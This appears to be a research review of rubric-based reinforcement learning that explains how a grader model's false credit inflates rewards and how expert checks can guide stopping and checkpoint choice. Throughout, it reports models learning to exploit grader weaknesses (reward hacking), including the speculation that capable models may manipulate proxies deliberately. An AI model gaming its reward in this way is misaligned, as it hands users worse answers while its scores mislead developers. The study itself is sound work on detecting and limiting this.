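# Using expert disagreement with the grader to stop reinforcement learning and choose a checkpoint

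## What is measured, and what has to be decided?

Reinforcement learning trains a language model by having it produce answers, scoring them, and adjusting the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. It works best where a program can check the answer, as in arithmetic or code. Programs can't check medical advice, legal analysis or most writing in this way, so developers have turned to rubrics, which are lists of criteria for one prompt. A second language model, the training grader, applies the rubric to each answer, and its score is the reward. Training reinforces whatever the grader scores highly, including mistakes, so the scores can keep rising after qualified people would say the answers have stopped improving. The grader's score is therefore poor evidence for deciding when to stop training or which saved version of the model to keep.

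### From rubric to reward

*Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), an early statement of the method, gives each prompt a set of criteria, each with a weight and a yes-or-no test. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) includes a rubric with sixteen criteria for a question about the age at which children typically get nursemaid's elbow, a partial dislocation common in toddlers. One criterion requires the answer to say that the injury is most common between ages 1 and 4, another requires it to put the peak between 2 and 3, and another requires it to leave out treatment and diagnosis. A less sensible one requires the answer to use two synonyms for the condition at least twice each.

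Training repeats a short cycle. The model receives a prompt and writes several answers to it, sixteen in the runs of Yang and colleagues. The training grader reads each answer next to the rubric and returns a pass or a fail on every criterion. A weighted average then turns the verdicts into one number:

$$R = \frac{\sum_k w_k s_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

Here $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, and $s_k$ is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. With three criteria weighted 5, 3 and 2, an answer that passes the first and last earns (5 + 2)/10 = 0.7.

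Some rubrics also list faults, with negative weights, and papers count them differently. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) treats an avoided fault as a pass, which keeps the reward between 0 and 1. *RAR^2* (Yin, Huang and colleagues, 2026) subtracts points for a fault and leaves its weight out of the denominator. *Rubrics as Rewards* describes another variant, in which the grader reads the whole rubric and returns a single overall score. This is simpler, but it leaves no separate verdicts for an expert to check.

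The usual training algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), takes a group of answers to the same prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, divides by the spread, and makes the above-average answers more likely. If the grader overscores every answer by the same amount, the subtraction removes the error. If it overscores some answers more than others, training shifts the model toward whatever the grader overscores most.

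A run consists of hundreds of these steps, and developers periodically save a copy of the model, called a checkpoint. Mahmoud and colleagues evaluated a checkpoint every 25 steps, up to step 475 in their main medical run.

### Four cells

Suppose the training grader and an expert both judge one criterion on a large number of answers. Each answer falls into one of four cells, and the letters give the share of answers in each:

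| | Expert passes | Expert fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Grader passes** | a | b |
| **Grader fails** | c | d |

The shares add up to 1. The grader score on this criterion is a + b and the expert score is a + c. Subtracting one from the other gives the gap, (a + b) − (a + c) = b − c. Agreement, the share of verdicts that match, is a + d, or 1 − b − c. Cell b is false credit, reward for something an expert says is missing, and cell c is credit that the answer earned and did not get. The same identities hold for a whole rubric if each verdict counts in proportion to its weight and an avoided fault counts as a pass. (Published tables mostly count all criteria equally, so the gaps below are gaps in pass rates and may differ a little from gaps in reward.)

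The grader score includes both a and b, so it can rise because answers improve or because the grader gives more false credit. In one experiment in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026), the grader's acceptance rate on held-out problems rose from 0.57 to 0.91, with no detectable gain in the model's accuracy when it answered without random sampling. The expert score is much closer to what a developer wants to maximize, but it can't show on its own whether the grader is still a usable guide. Checking that requires the gap or the agreement. The gap can be small even when the grader makes many errors, because false credit and withheld credit cancel. Agreement counts all of these errors but doesn't show whether the grader was too generous or too strict.

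Some measured cases, in percent of all verdicts:

| Grader and reference | Source of the answers | b | c | Gap | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b against human experts, finance and law (Yin and colleagues) | First epoch of training | 13.7 | 14.1 | −0.5 | 72.2 |
| GPT-OSS-20B against three stronger models, medicine (Mahmoud and colleagues) | Starting model | 5.0 | 4.5 | +0.5 | 90.4 |
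| GPT-5-mini against the same three models, medicine (Mahmoud and colleagues) | Starting model | 7.7 | 1.4 | +6.3 | 91.0 |
| GPT-4o mini against one stronger model, medicine (Yang and colleagues) | Step 600 of training | 41.5 | 2.5 | +39.0 | 56.0 |

In the human-expert case, the grader is wrong on more than a quarter of the verdicts, but the gap is almost zero. Yin and colleagues tested three other graders the same way. All of the gaps were within about 1.1 points of zero, while agreement ranged from 72% to 83%, so the gap would have been useless for ranking the graders. Higher agreement also doesn't guarantee a smaller gap. Of the two graders from Mahmoud and colleagues, GPT-5-mini agrees with the reference slightly more often than GPT-OSS-20B, but its errors are mostly false credit and its gap is more than ten times as large.

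A bit of algebra ties the measures together. Since disagreement is b + c and the gap is b − c, false credit is

$$b = \frac{(1 - \text{agreement}) + \text{gap}}{2}$$

and anyone who reports both numbers has reported b as well. It also follows that the gap can never exceed the disagreement in size. High agreement therefore puts a ceiling on the gap, whereas a small gap guarantees nothing about agreement.

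All of this concerns errors in applying the rubric. An expert who faithfully applies the nursemaid's elbow rubric has to pass an answer that uses each synonym twice, so that answer is counted in cell a even though the repetition doesn't inform parents any better. Mahmoud and colleagues found this problem on a large scale. In the medical run with their stronger training grader, three frontier models preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they applied the rubric, but preferred the starting model on 78.4% without it. For the expert score to measure quality, experts have to give an overall grade as well as a verdict on each criterion.

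### Who plays the expert

In most published runs, no human expert graded the outputs. The reference is a panel of one or more stronger models, as in three of the four rows above. Mahmoud and colleagues use GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, and call the panel a stronger reference, not ground truth. *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026) reports a run with rising rewards and states that agreement with humans has not yet been measured. Yin and colleagues did use human experts, which is rare, but only for 100 training examples per benchmark, all from the first epoch of runs that lasted eight or twelve epochs. Two experts labelled each example independently, and a third settled their disagreements.

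The shortage comes from the number of verdicts a run requires. Mahmoud and colleagues grade answers to 300 prompts at every checkpoint, using rubrics that average about 26 criteria. That makes about 7,800 verdicts per checkpoint and nearly 150,000 over nineteen checkpoints, in a run that took about a day and a half. No group of doctors works that fast. Even the stronger model that Yang and colleagues use costs twenty times as much as their training grader, so they use it to score periodic samples rather than every training answer.

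Expert verdicts are noisy too. HealthBench is a set of medical conversations with grading criteria written by physicians. For many of the criteria, several physicians have judged the same answers. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports that the average physician's agreement with other physicians on these judgments is 0.65 in balanced F1, where 1 is perfect. So some of the disagreements in cells b and c would be there even if the grader made no mistakes.

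### Why the grader needs measuring again

Developers normally choose a training grader before training starts, so they test it on the starting model's answers. *Eat Your Precision* (2026) describes choosing among five candidates based on 40 such answers. Mahmoud and colleagues tested more thoroughly, with 1,000 prompts in each of two subjects. But even a large sample from the starting model doesn't include the different kind of answers the grader has to score after a few hundred training steps.

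Training also changes the answers systematically. A verdict in cell b earns the same reward as one in cell a, so any habit that earns false credit more often than its rivals becomes more common. A weakness that affected one answer in a hundred at validation can later affect most of them. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) studied systematic errors in the checkers that supply rewards. When false positives were tied to a particular behaviour, the outcome depended mainly on how often the behaviour appeared at the start and how well it aligned with the true reward. Simple error metrics from the start of training were not enough to judge a checker.

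The grader's accuracy therefore has to be measured on-policy, meaning on outputs sampled from the checkpoint being judged. A grader's accuracy can depend on which model wrote the answers, and this is easiest to see in mathematics, where the proof checker Lean supplies exact labels. In *Learning Lean Feedback for Efficient Proof-Candidate Evaluation on GPUs*, Milikic, Bamas and colleagues (2026) trained neural evaluators to predict whether Lean would accept a proof. One of them, a classifier with a fixed threshold, was right on 81.9% of the proof attempts by one publicly available model and 68.8% of those by another. The two sets also differed in their mix of theorems and their share of valid proofs, and both came from finished models, so this is not yet evidence that a grader becomes less accurate during a training run.

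*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* compares grader disagreement before and after rubric-based training in medicine, though with a weaker reference. On the untrained model's answers, a model from the training grader's family passed 27.5% of all the physician-written criteria while a stronger model failed them. After training, the figure was 44% to 46% in three separate runs. No clinician checked those verdicts, so part of the rise could be the stronger model's own errors. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review, reports a case in which a checker's rate of rejecting wrong answers fell from 0.68 to 0.17 as the model writing the answers got stronger. Nearly all the error rates in the review came from fixed sets of outputs.

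However, graders don't always become less reliable during training. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) tested a grader whose reward is a calibrated probability that the answer is correct, and compared its rewards with an answer key on all 25,600 samples of each run. The average reward never exceeded the model's true accuracy, even as the model's answers changed. A developer therefore can't assume either way whether a grader is still reliable by step 300.

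Written out, the on-policy gap at step $t$ is an average over the $N_t$ outputs sampled at that step:

$$G(t) = \frac{1}{N_t}\sum_{i=1}^{N_t}\left(\text{grader score}_i - \text{expert score}_i\right)$$

In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) could track a quantity like $G(t)$ throughout training because they had added a known bias to the grader and also recorded the score without that bias. They note that true quality is usually unobservable in real runs. Human experts can measure $G(t)$ only at the few checkpoints they grade.

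Changes in $G(t)$ are more informative than its level. Yang and colleagues argue that a fixed bias in the reference shifts its whole curve by a constant, so it cannot make that curve fall while the grader score rises. Their 39-point gap is a good reason for caution about levels, since the same two graders' scores were already 29 points apart earlier in the run. The argument fails if the reference's errors change as the answers change. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, which applies to people as well as to models.

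### Halting and selection

Both halting and selection use these measurements. In halting, the developer decides during the run whether to continue training, based on the checkpoints saved so far. Stopping early saves compute. In selection, the developer decides after the run which saved checkpoint to keep, using measurements from the whole run. A small run in *Autorubric* (2026) illustrates the difference between the two decisions. Training continued for five epochs, with the average training score declining in the last two. Of the monitored checkpoints, the one from step 25 performed best on 81 validation prompts.

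Mistakes in stopping and in selection therefore have different consequences. Stopping a run too late wastes compute, but the better early checkpoint is still on disk. If a run stops too early, the better later checkpoint is never trained unless someone notices and resumes the run. Selecting the wrong checkpoint gives users a worse model. Selection is also limited to the checkpoints that were saved. The runs in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* mostly saved one every 50 steps, so if performance peaked between two saves, the model from that peak is lost.

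Slow expert grades are much better suited to choosing a checkpoint than to deciding when to stop training. If grading takes a week and training takes a day and a half, the grades for step 100 arrive long after step 475. The developer can pause the run and wait, or use a faster signal to decide when to stop and reserve the experts for choosing among finished checkpoints, where they can all grade answers to the same prompts.

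The starting model always belongs among the candidates, though including it means grading one more batch of answers. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, training a 4-billion-parameter model raised its score from 26.6 to 32.1 on the kind of criteria that training optimized. On physician-written criteria that training had not used, its score fell from 54.1 to 26.0, again with a stronger model as the judge. A developer who cared about the physicians' criteria but compared only trained checkpoints could have picked the best of them and still shipped a model worse than the starting one.

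## What does research with gold reward models say about when to stop?

Finding the best stopping point of a run, even afterwards, requires knowing the model's true quality throughout. Experts are too slow and expensive to measure this, so research on reward models uses a large, trusted model in their place. Researchers can record this model's score, the gold reward, throughout a run, but they don't train on it. Such experiments have produced a formula for the best stopping point and several ways to choose when to stop before training begins. The shape of the reward curves is a useful guide for rubric-based training, but the numbers depend too much on the setup to carry over.

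### A gold model in place of experts

The standard experiment comes from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. A reward model is a language model trained to score answers as people would, usually on pairs in which someone has marked the better answer. Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as their gold model. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, marking the higher-scoring answer in each pair as better. They then trained smaller reward models, called proxies, on 90,000 of these labels. The proxies had 3 million to 3 billion parameters. Finally, they used reinforcement learning to train a 1.2-billion-parameter language model against each proxy. The proxy corresponds to the training grader and the gold model to the expert.

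During training, the proxy's score kept rising, while the gold reward rose to a peak and then fell. With a larger proxy, the peak was higher and came later.

One of their examples shows this happening on a single question. It uses best-of-n sampling, which involves no training. The model writes n answers, and the one with the highest proxy score wins. The question was a riddle, "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With ten candidates, the winner was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold reward of 0.48. With a hundred, the winner was an answer about tornadoes, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold reward of −0.34. With 30,000, it was an answer about potholes, and its gold reward of 0.55 was higher than the sponge's. Gold reward is this erratic on single questions, and the smooth rise and fall appears only in averages over many. The gold model also makes mistakes.

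### Where the curve peaks

Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against KL distance, which measures how far the trained model $\pi$ has moved from the starting model $\pi_0$:

$$\mathrm{KL} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right]$$

This compares the probability of each answer $y$ under the trained model with its probability under the starting model, averaged over the trained model's answers. A KL distance of 20 means that a typical answer has become about $e^{20}$, or half a billion, times as likely. A 200-token answer reaches that factor if each token (word fragment) becomes only about 10% more likely.

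The formula uses the square root of this distance, $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$. In the runs without a KL penalty, KL grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so $d$ grew roughly in proportion to training time. For reinforcement learning, the gold reward followed

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

where $R$ is the gain over the starting model, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted to the data. The peak is where the slope is zero:

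$$R'(d) = \alpha - \beta \log d - \beta = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad d^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}, \qquad R(d^*) = \beta d^*$$

For example, if $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.4$, then $d^* = e^{1.5}$, or about 4.5. Training should then stop at a KL distance of about 20, where the gain would be about 1.8 standard deviations of the gold reward, since Gao and colleagues scaled that reward to a standard deviation of 1.

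By algebra, stopping at a distance of $x$ times $d^*$ gives $x(1 - \log x)$ times the peak gain, whatever $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are.

| Distance at the stop, relative to $d^*$ | Share of the peak gain |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 85% |
| 0.8 | 98% |
| 1.25 | 97% |
| 1.5 | 89% |
| 2 | 61% |
| 2.72 | 0% |

If the formula holds, training doesn't have to stop exactly at the peak. Missing it by a fifth or a quarter loses at most about 3% of the gain, but a run that lasts nearly three times too long loses all of it. The earlier checkpoints are still on disk, so only a developer who ships the final one suffers that total loss.

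The constant $\alpha$ was about the same for every proxy, and $\beta$ shrank smoothly as the proxy grew, so training against a larger proxy could run longer. The size of the model being trained hardly mattered. A 6-billion-parameter model peaked at almost the same KL distance as the 1.2-billion one, although Gao and colleagues tried only these two sizes.

Gao and colleagues also worked out what should happen if developers replace the proxy during the run. If $k$ proxies, each trained on fresh labels, cover equal shares of the distance, the formula becomes $d(\alpha - \beta \log (d/k))$, and the peak is $k$ times as far away and $k$ times as high. They expected this prediction to fail for large $k$ and did not test it. If it holds even roughly, expert labels may be more useful for retraining the grader than for deciding when to stop.

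Gao and colleagues chose the formula by trying several forms, and it can't be right for very short runs, since its slope at the start is infinite. They predicted results in advance only for best-of-n, which follows a different curve, $d(\alpha - \beta d)$. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) applied the formula to methods that train directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. GPT-4 served as the gold model, comparing the trained model's summaries with reference summaries. The formula fitted GPT-4's judgments well, but a quadratic in $d$ fitted about equally well. Many of the runs peaked within the first quarter of a single pass through the data, so a developer who first evaluated the model at the end of the pass would have missed the best version.

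### A KL penalty as early stopping

Developers often try to prevent the decline by subtracting a multiple of the KL distance from the reward. The model then stops moving away from its starting point once further movement would increase the penalty more than the reward. In the experiments of Gao and colleagues, the penalty did not raise the best achievable gold reward. Models at the same KL distance had the same gold reward with or without it. A penalized run settled at some point on the same curve of gold reward against KL distance, so the penalty had much the same effect as stopping an unpenalized run at that point.

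At a given KL distance and gold reward, however, the penalized model had a higher proxy score, and therefore a larger gap between proxy and gold. One possible reason is that a penalized run takes more steps to cover the same distance, and some of the extra steps raise the proxy score without raising the gold reward. This matters when using the gap to compare checkpoints, because two models with the same gold reward can have different gaps if their runs used different penalties.

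Gao and colleagues mostly used default hyperparameters, the settings a developer chooses before training, and warned that the result might be particularly sensitive to them. Later work gives good reason to take the warning seriously. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of restraining a run and applied early stopping to all of them. Adding a KL penalty still raised a 3-billion-parameter model's win rate against reference answers from 44.2% to 52.8%, which suggests that the penalty isn't only a form of early stopping. The stopping signal was the win rate during training, which isn't a perfect guide to the peak, so imperfect stopping may explain part of the difference.

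A second experiment by Ackermann and colleagues is harder to reconcile with the older result. They periodically reset the point from which the penalty measures distance, so the penalty kept the model near a recent version of itself instead of the original. On a summarization task with an 8-billion-parameter gold model, this gave higher gold rewards than any fixed penalty they tried. For one small model, the win rate rose from 62.2% to 78.1%. So a different training method can raise the curve of gold reward against KL distance even with the same proxy, and a stopping distance found with one method may be wrong for another.

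The KL penalty made the biggest difference when the reward came from a language model acting as a judge, which is the closest of these cases to a rubric grader. The judge scored answers to school mathematics problems and could see the correct solution. A 1.5-billion-parameter model started at 37.5% accuracy on the test problems. Accuracy fell to 1.9% after training without a penalty, but rose to 55.5% with the KL penalty and to 67.8% with a penalty on steep gradients instead. Several developers have recently dropped the KL penalty for tasks where a program checks the answer. If it is dropped when a language model is the grader, the decision of when to stop becomes the only safeguard against such a fall in accuracy.

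### Setting a budget in advance

A developer who wants to fix a KL budget before training needs to know how much optimization the grader can bear. For proxies trained on comparisons, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, relate this to the amount of training data. If $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the KL budget, the achievable gain grows roughly as

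$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\; K)}$$

The reasoning treats optimization as picking the best of many random draws. The best of $N$ draws from a bell curve exceeds the average by about $\sqrt{2 \log N}$ standard deviations. A budget of $K$ lets the model in effect pick the best of about $e^K$ answers. But $M$ comparisons cover at most $2M$ answers, so beyond some point a larger budget only means choosing among answers the proxy has no information about.

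They advise letting $K$ grow in step with $\log(pM)$, where $p$ is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. A smaller $K$ leaves some of the data unused, and a larger one risks a decline. Because the growth is logarithmic, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000, the range they tested, only roughly doubles $\log M$, from 6.4 to 12.6. Using 500 times the data therefore allows about twice the $K$ and raises the ceiling on the gain by only 40%.

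Aouad and colleagues tested the law with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. It explained 95% to 99% of the variation in the peak gold reward. A version of the law that uses $\log M$ without the square root fitted almost as well (99.0% against 99.2% in the main test) and slightly better in two of the ten tests, so the exact form is still uncertain. The tests used best-of-n sampling and a reweighting of sampled answers, and did not include reinforcement learning or human preferences.

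This doesn't give developers a number to use as a budget. Nobody knows $p$ for a real task, and Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL distance than best-of-n for the same gain. A rubric grader usually hasn't been trained on comparisons for the task, so it has no $M$. Even so, the budget should depend on how much information the grader's scores carry about true quality, and large improvements in the grader may justify only modest increases in the budget.

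There is a more direct way to predict the peak, using only answers from the starting model. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, build on a known result about training with a KL penalty of strength $\lambda$. The ideal outcome of such training is the starting model with each answer's probability multiplied by $e^{g/\lambda}$ and rescaled, where $g$ is the answer's grader score. So if experts have scored a sample of the starting model's answers, the expert score after ideal training is a weighted average:

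$$\text{predicted expert score} = \frac{\sum_i e^{g_i/\lambda}\, e_i}{\sum_i e^{g_i/\lambda}}$$

Here $g_i$ is the grader's score for answer $i$, and $e_i$ is the expert's. Monteiro Paes and colleagues suggest using this calculation to choose between reward models without training on any of them. Repeating the calculation for smaller and smaller $\lambda$ also shows the whole rise and fall.

Suppose 90% of the starting model's answers to a prompt are ordinary, and the grader and the expert both score them 0.5. Another 9% are good, and both score them 0.8. The last 1% exploit a weakness in the grader, which scores them 1.0 while the expert scores them 0.2.

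| Penalty $\lambda$ | KL distance | Grader score | Expert score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| 0.15 | 0.6 | 0.68 | 0.56 |
| 0.10 | 1.6 | 0.81 | 0.52 |
| 0.05 | 3.9 | 0.97 | 0.29 |

Mild optimization mostly favours the good answers because they outnumber the exploits nine to one, but stronger optimization favours the exploits because they score higher. The prediction can show this shift only if the sample includes exploits, which make up 1% of answers. A sample of 40 answers would contain none about two times in three, and the predicted expert score would then rise toward 0.8 without ever falling.

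Even with a good sample, the method predicts only what ideal training would do. In experiments by Monteiro Paes and colleagues, GRPO and an older algorithm, PPO, gained much less reward at each KL distance than the theory allows, while best-of-n came close to the limit. They also tested their estimates only when the same reward was used for optimization and evaluation. Nobody has yet shown that the method predicts where a real run against a flawed grader will peak.

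### Stopping on a bound for the error

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) derives a stopping rule with a guarantee. Using the rule requires knowing in advance the largest possible angle $\theta$ between the true reward and the proxy.

The angle between two rewards has a precise meaning in a small environment with a finite list of states and actions. A reward is a vector with one number for each action in each state. A policy, or way of choosing actions, corresponds to a vector of how often it takes each action in each state. The policy's expected reward is the dot product of these two vectors. If the angle between two rewards is zero, they rank all policies in the same order, and the rankings can differ more as the angle grows.

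Training moves the policy's vector. At first it can head straight in the direction of the proxy reward. Sooner or later it runs into a limit, since no action can have a frequency below zero, and from then on it has to slide along the boundary. The same amount of movement now earns less proxy reward. If $\varphi$ is the angle between the movement and the proxy, the gain per unit of movement is proportional to $\cos \varphi$. The true reward may lie up to $\theta$ further away, at an angle of $\varphi + \theta$ to the movement, and it can start to fall once this exceeds 90 degrees. That happens when

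$$\cos \varphi < \sin \theta$$

The rule therefore stops training when the proxy gain per unit of movement drops below $\sin \theta$ times its maximum. If $\theta$ is 30 degrees, for example, training stops when the proxy gain per unit of movement drops below half its maximum.

Karwowski and colleagues tested this rule on grid worlds, random environments and decision trees, none with more than a few hundred states. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments without the rule, and in none with it. But the rule also gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. It has to stop training as soon as any possible true reward within the angle could fall, even though most of them would keep rising, and in about four out of five experiments there was no decline to prevent.

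Such a rule could stop training too early to be useful. In a platform game where the proxy rewards moving right, the true reward might be for falling into the first pit. A beginner who starts moving right falls into pits more often, so both rewards rise at first. A rule that guards against every true reward of this kind would have to stop training before the player learns to jump. But the bound on the angle excludes rewards so opposed to the proxy. The angle also reflects complete courses of play, where jumping over pits and falling into them lead to very different results, and not just the first improvements. Stopping too early is therefore a greater concern when $\theta$ is large, which fits the finding that losses were smaller at small angles.

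The rule requires a value for $\theta$, which Karwowski and colleagues note could be estimated from expert judgement. As a loose analogy, a correlation of 0.8 between grader scores and expert scores corresponds to an angle of about 37 degrees, and the rule would stop training when the rate of gain fell to 60% of the maximum. But a correlation measured on the starting model's answers does not put an upper bound on the angle for later answers, and if the true angle is larger than $\theta$, the guarantee no longer holds. In the worst case, the decline is as bad as it would be without the rule. For a language model, the policy's vector would also need entries for an astronomical number of possible texts, so a developer could only approximate it from samples. The rule helps show what gains a developer would give up for certainty, but nobody could apply it to a rubric run today.

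### Stopping at a known grader score

The remaining approach bases the stopping point on the reward itself. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) define a proxy point as the value of the proxy reward beyond which true quality falls. They trained GPT-2, a small early language model, to continue everyday conversations. One reward measured the overlap in wording with a reference reply, and another measured whether the reply had the same intent, such as asking or informing. Instead of human ratings, they used an average of other automatic measures of text quality and diversity. To find the proxy points, they trained against each reward alone, plotted this average against the reward, and took the reward value where the average peaked.

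Once the proxy points are known, training can continue with each reward held at its proxy point. Moskovitz and colleagues do this by adjusting the weight of each reward during the run, while otherwise keeping the model as close as possible to its starting point. This gave better results than ordinary training with fixed weights, and the results held up when they trained for three times as long. Inaccurate targets hurt performance, however. It leveled off lower when the targets were set 10% too low, and it got worse when they were 10% too high, because the model kept optimizing rewards that had stopped being useful.

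Finding the points took ten runs. Moskovitz and colleagues also describe a way to search for them in a single run of twice the normal length, checking true quality at one set of targets and then moving to another. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) instead describes repeating the search several times with a learned reward model and a gold model, then keeping the most conservative point.

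A threshold on the grader score is practical because the score is already available at every step. It may also carry over between optimization methods better than a KL budget does. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning and best-of-n looked much more alike when they plotted gold reward against proxy score than when they plotted it against KL distance. But they also found that a KL penalty raises the proxy score that accompanies a given gold reward. If an unpenalized run reaches its best gold reward at a proxy score of 2.0, stopping a penalized run at 2.0 would be too early. The threshold therefore has to come from runs with the same settings.

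Moskovitz and colleagues found that the best pair of values for their two rewards differed from the two separate proxy points, because the rewards were correlated. They could account for this by fitting a surface over two dimensions. A medical rubric with 26 criteria, many of them related, would need far more data than any expert panel could provide. A single threshold on the total score is feasible, but the same total can come from many different mixtures of earned and false credit.

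### From gold models to experts

Runs with rubric graders show a similar rise and fall, so the analogy between gold models and experts has some basis. It is weakest on the number and consistency of scores. Aouad and colleagues evaluated 8,192 answers to each of 128 prompts, which required more than a million gold scores, far more than a panel of experts could provide. A gold model also gives the same answer the same score every time, which experts don't. The smooth curves in this research depend a lot on that volume and consistency. With a few hundred expert grades at each of a few checkpoints, a peak of the same height could be impossible to detect.

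Another difference is that researchers can query a gold model at any step during the run. Moskovitz and colleagues acknowledge that their methods all need some access to the true objective, and they suggest occasionally freezing training to ask human evaluators. Their single-run search would need such a pause for every set of targets it tries.

The errors also have different causes. The proxies in these experiments learn from the gold model's labels and make errors because they are small or have seen too few labels, so more parameters and more data reliably help. A rubric grader typically has not been trained on judgments from the experts who check it. It may misread a criterion or accept a confident assertion as proof, and a larger grader will not necessarily reduce such errors at the rate that $\beta$ improves with proxy size. Flaws in the rubric add further errors. Gao and colleagues acknowledge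 a related limitation, that their work measures how the proxy differs from the gold model but not how the gold model differs from what people want.

The formula can't hold over the full range of a rubric score, because it predicts a gold reward that falls without limit and a rubric score has a fixed minimum. Gao and colleagues also cautioned that the pattern might not hold once models could manipulate a proxy deliberately. They thought their GPT-3-era models were too weak to do this, but the models now in training are far more capable.

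A developer can still fit the formula to expert grades from their own run instead of borrowing constants from another. In the example with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.4$, suppose experts grade the starting model and the checkpoints at $d = 1$ and $d = 3$. With no grading error, the measured gains would be 1.00 and 1.68, and the formula would put the peak at a KL distance of 20. If the second gain were measured 0.1 too low or too high, the predicted peak would move to 14 or 30. Stopping at either of these points would lose less than 3% of the gain, because the curve is so flat near its peak.

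The choice of formula is a bigger risk. A quadratic, which worked about as well for Rafailov and colleagues, peaks at a KL distance of about 8 when drawn through the same error-free points. The two curves never differ by more than 0.12 between the two graded checkpoints, so more grades in that range would hardly help to choose between them. But at $d = 6$, one predicts a gain of 1.7 and the other a loss of 0.6. The most informative checkpoint to grade is therefore well past the predicted peak, and to get it the developer must let the run continue beyond the point where the formula would have stopped it.

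## How much has stopping at the right point been worth in rubric-based training?

The value of stopping at the right point is the difference, on a score not used in training, between the best checkpoint in a run and the one the developer would otherwise have shipped. In the rubric-based runs published in 2026, this difference ranges from zero to more than 20 points out of 100. Most of the evidence comes from two papers that graded checkpoints throughout training. Both used stronger models as graders instead of human experts, so these estimates are only as reliable as those models' grades.

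### One model, two graders

Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter model, in four separate runs, using a weak and a strong grader on medical prompts and again on science prompts. All other settings were identical. The medical runs used 12,519 training prompts and the science runs 19,806, with rubrics from RubricHub, a public collection written by language models. Before training, the weak grader, GPT-4o mini, agreed with the panel of three frontier models on 82.9% of medical verdicts and 75.8% of science verdicts. The strong grader, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed on 92.1% in both subjects. It costs substantially more to run, which is partly why weak graders remain common.

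The panel graded a checkpoint every 25 steps. For the medical runs, GPT-4.1 also graded a checkpoint every 50 steps on 1,000 HealthBench conversations. The table gives these HealthBench scores out of 100 and the share of each run's best gain that a developer would have kept by shipping that checkpoint.

| Step | Weak grader | Share of best gain | Strong grader | Share of best gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
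| 0 | 21.4 | 0% | 21.4 | 0% |
| 100 | 25.5 | 51% | 26.6 | 49% |
| 200 | 29.3 | 100% | 30.3 | 85% |
| 300 | 28.2 | 87% | 31.7 | 98% |
| 350 | 28.5 | 90% | 31.9 | 100% |
| 450 | 27.7 | 81% | 31.6 | 97% |

With the weak grader, the score peaked at step 200 and then fell 1.5 points by step 450, losing 19% of its gain, although the paper's text gives 25%. Mahmoud and colleagues describe the score with the strong grader as improving through the final checkpoint, but it was roughly flat from step 300. In a second evaluation, which used steps between those in the first, the score was highest at step 375 and 0.6 points lower at the last step tested. The starting model's score differed by about 0.2 points between the two evaluations, so such small differences don't mean much.

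If a developer had stopped the strong run at step 200 because that was the right length for the weak run, it would have finished 1.6 points below its best checkpoint. That is slightly more than the weak run lost by continuing to step 450. The right stopping point for one run can therefore be wrong for another that differs only in its grader. In both runs, stopping far too early lost the most points. At step 100 each run had about half of its peak gain, whereas the weak run still had four-fifths of its peak gain at step 450.

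The choice of grader mattered more than the choice of checkpoint. The strong run passed the weak run's best score by step 200, and its last checkpoint beat that score by 2.3 points. Yet the two graders were not far apart in how well they agreed with human experts. Mahmoud and colleagues compared them with medical and science experts on about 3,200 verdicts per subject, using macro-F1, which weights passes and fails equally. The weak grader scored 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science. The strong grader scored 80.2 and 80.1, about the same as the members of the panel. The answers in this comparison came from GPT-4 models, so the gap between the graders may have been larger on the answers that training produced.

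The grader score did not indicate when the panel's score had peaked. In all four runs, the grader score was highest at the final checkpoint or within one evaluation of it, even as the panel rejected a growing share of the criteria that the weak grader newly credited. On the panel's score, the weak medical run rose from 24.6 to 37.9 by step 250, then fell to 36.0 by step 450. The weak science run rose from 30.2 to 35.7, then fell by only 0.5 points.

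Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the weak medical run with models of 14 and 32 billion parameters. Across the three sizes, choosing the checkpoint with the highest grader score would have lost between 0.45 and 1.81 points of panel score. The largest model's panel score peaked at step 400, the end of its run, so stopping earlier would not have improved it.

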